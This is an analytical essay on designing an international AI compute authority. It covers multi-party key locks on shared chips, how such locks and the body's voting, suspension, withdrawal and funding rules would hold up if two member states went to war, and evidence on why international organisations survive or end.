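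When Arden and Brava go to war, each will presumably refuse to sign for the other. Each then needs signatures from two of the three countries at peace. The lock treats both belligerents alike, and the other three key holders make the decisions about them. Arden will therefore put pressure on those three, and needs to win over only two.

The pool also becomes less reliable. Suppose each willing holder manages to sign in time on 90% of occasions:

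| Situation | Signatures needed from willing holders | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, all five willing | Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% |
| Arden's job, with Brava refusing | Any 3 of 4 | 94.8% |
| Another member's job, with Arden and Brava both refusing | All 3 of 3 | 72.9% |

In the last case, each country at peace gains a veto when the war begins. The treaty could suspend both belligerents' keys and require only two of the remaining three, which would raise the chance of approval back to 97.2%. But the chips can't detect that a war has begun, so someone would have to sign an instruction to change the approval rule. If both belligerents opposed it, the other three countries would all have to agree at least once.

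Arden might also capture Brava's key, much as Germany obtained signatures from the Czechoslovak central bank in 1939. Arden would then have two keys and need help from only one more country. Brava should therefore keep its key abroad, perhaps in a data embassy, and the other holders should be able to replace the key quickly.

### If no signature arrives

If the chips stop working when they receive no signature, a host that seizes them will eventually be left with useless hardware. But anyone who can block the signatures can also shut down the pool. Arden would have a reason to try, because closing the pool to both sides would increase its advantage over Brava. It might cut the pool's network link or persuade three key holders not to sign.

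If the chips keep running without a signature, the pool can keep working when a network cable breaks, but the lock gives almost no protection against seizure. The host can disconnect the chips from the network and use them for as long as they last.

A longer allowance lets the pool run longer without signatures, but it also lets a thief do more computing. On a site with 100,000 chips, a week's allowance comes to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk. A 90-day allowance would be enough for the whole training run in the earlier examples. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training should therefore use a short allowance and accept that the chips will stop if signatures don't arrive. For a pool that mainly serves hospitals and universities, a month or more seems better, perhaps followed by a period at a tenth of normal speed so that small jobs can continue.

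The internet's naming system already relies on a lock of this kind. At least three of seven trusted people must normally attend a ceremony in person to use the main key that protects the system, usually every three months. In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, the organisers prepared nine months' worth of signatures in one session. Key holders for a compute pool could also approve months of use in advance if they expected a war, but the host state could then seize the pool and use it for up to nine months without them.

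### How mature the hardware is

The technology for splitting a key among several holders is established, but the technology for building the lock into an AI chip is not. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty, including enforcement built into the chip, are also the least developed. He cites one assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Another estimate in his paper is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years to get them into enough data centres. On that estimate, if the companies had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the locks would become widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034.

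One design scatters security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. But no single casing protects them, and an attacker can physically reach each one. A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect, but all the security depends on that one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. These are designed for finding faults and are accessible to software, so they would do little to stop a government that controlled the building.

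Ansari thinks treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and needn't make it impossible. That standard works for peacetime inspections, when a broken seal leads to questions, but it offers much less protection against a host that has openly seized the pool during a war.

The company that designs the chip may also have a hidden way to unlock it without the five keyholders. If the company can install new low-level code, it may be able to replace the lock, and its government may be able to order it to do so. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips did not and should not contain kill switches. To rule out hidden access, the treaty would have to require three of the five keyholders to sign every update as well, and let all five examine the design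 before the factory made the chips.

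## Votes, suspension, withdrawal and money

A government that can't reach the chips or their keys can still stop a compute authority from working. It can vote to suspend its enemy, withdraw along with its allies, or stop paying. International organisations have faced such moves for two centuries, and political scientists have studied which organisations lasted.

### How often international organisations end

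Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them had ceased to exist. She used hazard analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of ending at any given time, and added four case studies. She also compared technical bodies, such as those for post or weights and measures, with all others in periods of upheaval:

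| Period | Technical bodies that ended | Other bodies that ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–23 | 11% | 46% |
| 1929–38 | 29% | 24% |
| 1939–49 | 16% | 38% |

The numbers behind these percentages are small. In the last period, 4 of 25 technical bodies ended and 15 of 39 others.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks technical bodies last partly because their work has little direct effect on which state is stronger. A compute authority's work of counting chips would be technical but would have a large effect, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. Being new would also count against it. Of the bodies less than ten years old in 1939–49, 55% ended, compared with an average of 27%. Technical bodies did worse only during the Great Depression, when she suspects they ran out of money.

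Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, took a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. By the end, 89 still existed, 36 had died outright, 16 had given way to a successor and 9 had merged into another body. The authors tested whether flexible treaties helped, by which they meant clauses on withdrawal and amendment, loosely worded mandates, and majority voting. Apart from a mixed result for majority voting, they found no effect. The size of the staff mattered much more. In this kind of analysis a coefficient β multiplies the risk by e^β, and for organisations with more than 50 staff it was −1.46 over the whole period and −2.22 after 1945:

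$$e^{-1.46} \approx 0.23 \qquad e^{-2.22} \approx 0.11$$

Organisations with large staffs had roughly a ninth to a quarter of the risk of outright death that small ones had. Only four large organisations in the sample died that way, among them the League of Nations. But governments give more staff to organisations they value, so staff size may not be the cause of the lower risk. The effect could also be exaggerated, because exact staff numbers were missing mostly for organisations that had failed, and Debre and Dijkstra counted a body as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff.

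An organisation can also survive in name only. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) measured the activity of international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were working, 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies. Working organisations tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy independently. In a later policy brief, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record. A monitoring body could apply the same test by publishing how many sites it inspected each month, so that members would notice if inspections stopped while the office stayed open.

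### Whether war between members ends them

Most of this research is about survival in general. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compares turbulent periods with calm ones, and Gray asks why some bodies stay active. But Debre and Dijkstra test whether war between members affects survival, using a yearly record of whether any two members of an organisation had used force against each other. They find no significant effect.

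That result is weaker than it sounds. Their estimate for the whole period is −0.184, with a standard error of 0.438, so the 95% range for the effect on the risk of death is:

$$e^{-0.184 \pm 1.96 \times 0.438} \approx 0.35 \text{ to } 1.96$$

War between members might have cut the risk by almost two thirds or nearly doubled it. The best estimate for replacement by a successor is a fivefold increase in risk, but the sample has only 16 replacements, so the range is far too wide to rely on. The measure is also crude, because in an organisation that includes nearly every country, some pair of members will have used force in most years, even if the fighting had nothing to do with the organisation's work.

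An institution can also survive without being neutral. The Bank for International Settlements counts as a survivor in this research, and so would a compute authority that kept working for Arden after expelling Brava.

### Who can suspend whom

Suppose two members of a compute authority, Arden and Brava, are at war, and each wants to suspend the other. The members have 100 votes in total, divided roughly in proportion to what they pay. Arden has 30 votes and its allies have 25, while Brava has 20 and its allies have 5. States not involved in the war have the other 20.

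If a simple majority decides, Arden's side can suspend Brava with its own 55 votes. A two-thirds rule gives Brava some protection, because it raises the requirement to 67 and Arden's side then needs 12 of the 20 votes held by uninvolved states. Brava's side can't suspend Arden under either rule, because it has only 25 votes and reaches 45 if every uninvolved state joins it.

One might try to make the vote fairer by excluding the states with most at stake:

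| Who may vote | Majority needed | To suspend Brava | To suspend Arden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51 of 100 | Arden's side alone | Not possible |
| Everyone | 67 of 100 | Arden's side and 12 uninvolved votes | Not possible |
| Everyone but the accused | Simple majority | Arden's side alone | Brava's side and 11 uninvolved votes |
| Everyone but the accused | Two thirds | Arden's side alone | Not possible |
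| Everyone but Arden and Brava | 26 of 50 | Arden's allies and 1 uninvolved vote | Not possible |
| Everyone but Arden and Brava | 34 of 50 | Arden's allies and 9 uninvolved votes | Not possible |
| Uninvolved states only | 11 of 20 | 11 uninvolved votes | 11 uninvolved votes |

Excluding only the accused state from the vote would leave Brava unprotected, even though the rule sounds fair. Without Brava's 20 votes, a two-thirds majority is 54 of the remaining 80, and Arden's side has 55. The League of Nations used this rule when it expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland.

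Excluding both belligerents helps Brava a little under a simple majority, because Arden's allies hold exactly half the remaining votes and need one more. It hurts Brava under a two-thirds rule, because Arden's side loses 30 votes but the number needed to pass a motion falls by 33, so Arden's side has to win over 9 uninvolved votes instead of 12. Arden remains safe under either rule, because Brava's allies and all the uninvolved states together have only 25 of the 50 votes.

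Only the last rule in the table lets the members suspend either belligerent on the same terms. It would leave the decision to states with a fifth of the votes, and the states paying most of the costs might never accept that. Arden could also concentrate its bribes and threats on a few small governments. The rule also needs a way to decide which states are uninvolved. The treaty could exclude any state that had a defence pact with a belligerent before the war or had supplied it with weapons since the war began. In a war between the United States and China, that would exclude most of the other countries with much computing power.

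Equal votes would change the result, because either country could then be suspended. Suppose the authority has 20 members with one vote each. Arden has five allies, Brava has one, and 12 states are uninvolved. A simple majority is 11, so Arden's side needs five uninvolved states to suspend Brava, and Brava's side needs nine to suspend Arden. The Chinese-led organisation WAICO gives each member one vote, but it has no frontier compute pool to share out. Forethought's plan uses Intelsat-style shares, which would give the United States a simple majority by itself.

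### When nobody has enough votes

Consensus protects Brava from suspension, since Brava can veto it. But it also lets a single member close down anything that needs renewal, as Russia did with the OSCE's monitors in Ukraine. Whether consensus protects the body therefore depends on what happens when members don't agree. To limit the damage from a deadlock, the treaty can give the body an open-ended mandate, repeat last year's budget automatically and keep the director in office until the members choose a successor.

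Requiring a high majority has a similar drawback. If the authority in the example required 80 votes for a suspension, Arden's side and all the uninvolved states could not suspend Brava, because together they have only 75. But if Arden then seized the authority's chips on its own territory, the other members could not suspend Arden from the rest of the pool. Even with all of Arden's allies voting against it, the other members would have only 70 votes.

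The treaty could avoid that vote by making some consequences automatic. For instance, a state that seized the pool's chips would lose its computing time until it gave them back, unless the other members voted to restore its time sooner. This works for facts that outsiders can check, but it would give the staff too much power if they had to decide whether Arden had used the pool for a "military purpose".

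Debre and Dijkstra's results on voting suggest another cost, which falls mainly in the early years. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of death at first than those that needed consensus, and a lower one later. In their simplest model, the extra risk disappears when:

$$4.96 - 1.93 \ln t = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad t \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

They suggest that voting coalitions may take time to settle. Only 12 of the 60 bodies with majority voting had ceased to exist, so the exact figure is unreliable. The finding still gives a new compute authority some reason to require broad agreement at first and move to majority votes later, although amending the rules would itself need broad agreement.

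### Grounds for suspension

A treaty can let members suspend a state for its conduct towards the authority, such as blocking inspectors or failing to pay, or for its conduct elsewhere, such as starting a war. The second ground seems just to most people, but it requires members to decide who the aggressor is, and Arden's 55 votes would count in that decision.

Suspended states often leave rather than wait to be readmitted. After military coups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, the West African bloc ECOWAS suspended all three, and they left to form their own alliance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, interpret these departures as an attempt to save face.

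Suspending a member of a monitoring body could help the offender if it also ended inspections. The treaty should therefore allow the suspension only of a member's rights, such as its votes, council seat and computing time, and keep its duties in force. A government that has lost its rights will be less willing to admit inspectors, but it would have no legal excuse for refusing them. Suspension for nonpayment also needs a wartime exception. Brava should be able to pay later and keep its vote if sanctions or bombed banks stop its transfer.

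### Notice and withdrawal

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and other records and found 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, about 80% of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. That is only three or four withdrawals a year across all countries and organisations. About 90% of threats to leave were not carried out, and about half the states that did leave eventually rejoined. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from the other members' or if their power was declining. They were not more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers, which is encouraging for an inspectorate.

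One departure usually does little harm. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft of research that the same two scholars published in 2024, finds that an organisation is more likely to die when several members leave. The 2026 brief adds that a founder's exit is more dangerous than an ordinary member's. A war could cause both if Arden were a founder and its allies left with it. But these studies cover departures for every reason and don't separate the ones that followed a war between members.

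Most organisations require six months' to a year's notice of withdrawal, which in peacetime leaves time to negotiate. A belligerent that gave notice on the first day of a long war would be free of its obligations before the war ended, so a compute treaty needs a different rule for wartime. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, withdrawal normally takes six months, but a state at war cannot leave until the conflict ends. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all at peace, gave notice in 2025. The wartime rule did not make Ukraine comply. Ukraine couldn't leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although no clause allows that.

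A strict withdrawal rule would also keep some states from joining. Suppose membership is worth 4 units a year to Brava, and being unable to leave during a war would mean a loss of 60. If Brava sees a 5% chance of war each year, its expected annual loss is 3 and it joins. At 10%, the expected loss is 6 and it stays out. If it could leave freely, it would join either way, but Arden couldn't count on inspections in Brava during a war, when they matter most. The strict rule keeps away the states most likely to fight, so the authority might have a good record mainly because its members were peaceful.

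Debre and Dijkstra found no sign that withdrawal clauses made organisations end sooner, so easy exit may do little harm to a body's survival. But it still weakens each member's promise to the others. A pool could reduce that problem by letting a state leave on normal notice but keeping its chips until the war ended. The pool would then pay the state the chips' remaining value, which wouldn't be much after a long war.

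The treaty should also specify who gets the chips if the whole authority closes. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, studied 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets passed to other bodies in 21 cases. If the treaty names no successor, the host state would be well placed to keep the chips.

### Contributions and income of its own

Members can starve a body that they can't outvote. In the voting example, suppose each member pays the same share of the budget as its share of the votes, and the authority has saved enough to cover six months' spending. If it keeps spending at the same rate, its savings last:

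$$\text{months} = \frac{6}{\text{share of the budget lost}}$$

If Arden stops paying its 30% share, the authority's reserves will cover the gap for 20 months. If Arden's allies stop too, the authority loses 55% of its contributions and the reserves last about 11 months. Arden's side could therefore threaten to close the pool within a year even if it failed to win a two-thirds vote against Brava. A cap on any one member's contribution would weaken this threat, but the other members would have to pay more.

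Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's case studies suggest that having its own income helps an organisation survive. The International Bureau of Education, a small body in Geneva, issued postage stamps from 1940 to pay for sending books to prisoners of war, and had distributed more than 600,000 books by the end of the war. The BIS supported itself through its banking business, and the Danube Commission through tolls, at least while there was shipping to charge.

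An allocating body could sell computing time. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the 700 megawatts that a million chips draw would cost about $490 million a year, before cooling. If the pool rented out a tenth of its chips at $2 an hour, and customers used them all year, it would earn:

$$100{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times \$2 \approx \$1.75 \text{ billion}$$

The rental income would pay for the electricity and a large staff, but not for new hardware. Replacing a fifth of the chips each year at $31,000 per chip would cost $6.2 billion, so the members would still have to contribute. In a war the pool could postpone those purchases and live on its rental income for a while. War emptied the Danube of ships, but it may raise demand for computing power. Even so, sanctions could stop customers from paying, and the pool would have to turn away buyers acting for a belligerent.

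A monitoring body has nothing similar to sell. It could charge a levy on new chips. A levy of 0.1% of the price, or $31 a chip, would raise $155 million on sales of five million chips. Nvidia would be the obvious company to collect it, which means the US government could stop the payments. An endowment would be safer, but the members would have to keep it in several countries so that no single government could freeze it all. At a 4% annual return, they would have to put in about $3.9 billion at the start to produce the same income.

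### Staff and their loyalty

A monitoring body that kept inspectors at large data centres around the clock would soon pass Debre and Dijkstra's threshold of 50 staff. Debre and Dijkstra describe several ways a large secretariat can keep an organisation going, such as finding compromises between members or raising money elsewhere when a member stops paying. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, raised money elsewhere after the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding it. But officials also have salaries and pensions to protect, and in a war they might keep the office open by giving in to the stronger side.

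Governments can lend officials to an organisation, which is cheap and brings in people with recent experience. But a lent official expects to return home, and her government controls her next promotion. Permanent staff depend less on their governments, though not completely. From 1953 the United States investigated the loyalty of Americans working for the UN, and the organisation dismissed some of those who refused to answer questions. A compute authority would also have to compete for engineers with AI companies that pay far more. Gray's findings suggest that if it lost that competition, it could become a "zombie", an organisation that keeps operating but makes little progress on its mandate.

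If Arden and Brava went to war, the authority could move their nationals off all files about either country. This would be fairer than dismissing them and would protect them from charges of treason at home. It would work only if enough qualified people from other countries remained. If half the experts on large training runs were American or Chinese, as seems likely at first, the authority could lose half its expertise in a war between the two. It should train engineers from many countries before a war starts.

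### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. He had ordered a review of American memberships the previous February (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). Only a handful of the 66, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. The United States stayed in the IAEA, and in September it helped to draft the resolution that reported Iran to the Security Council.

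Departures from larger organisations show the financial risk more clearly. The United States, the largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), left on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. In May 2025, eight months before the exit took effect, the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the WHO had first proposed, and agreed to raise their own fixed contributions by 20%. The notice period gave them time to make cuts and replace some of the money, but American funding did not continue through it.

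A member can do similar damage by staying but not paying its dues. In 2011 the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, after the agency admitted Palestine. The United States had been providing 22% of the regular budget. It stayed a member until the end of 2018, left, came back in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. UNESCO survived, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take such returns as a reason to let former members rejoin. But five years without a member's money would harm a compute pool more than a museum programme, because a pool that couldn't buy new chips for that long would fall far behind the frontier.

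Sometimes a member can win concessions just by threatening to leave. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which runs the world's system for exchanging mail. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and he dropped the threat before the notice period ended. A compute authority would be more exposed to this kind of pressure, because the United States would be its largest funder and main source of chips. In a war involving an American ally, the United States could threaten to leave unless the authority suspended the ally's enemy.

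These withdrawals happened without any war between the United States and the other members, and many had to do with American domestic politics. A reserve fund covers only part of the risk of an American withdrawal. If the withdrawal left an allocating body short of money, the other members could pay more or shrink the pool. But a monitoring body would lose the right to inspect about three quarters of the world's AI compute, and more money from the other members would not restore that right.
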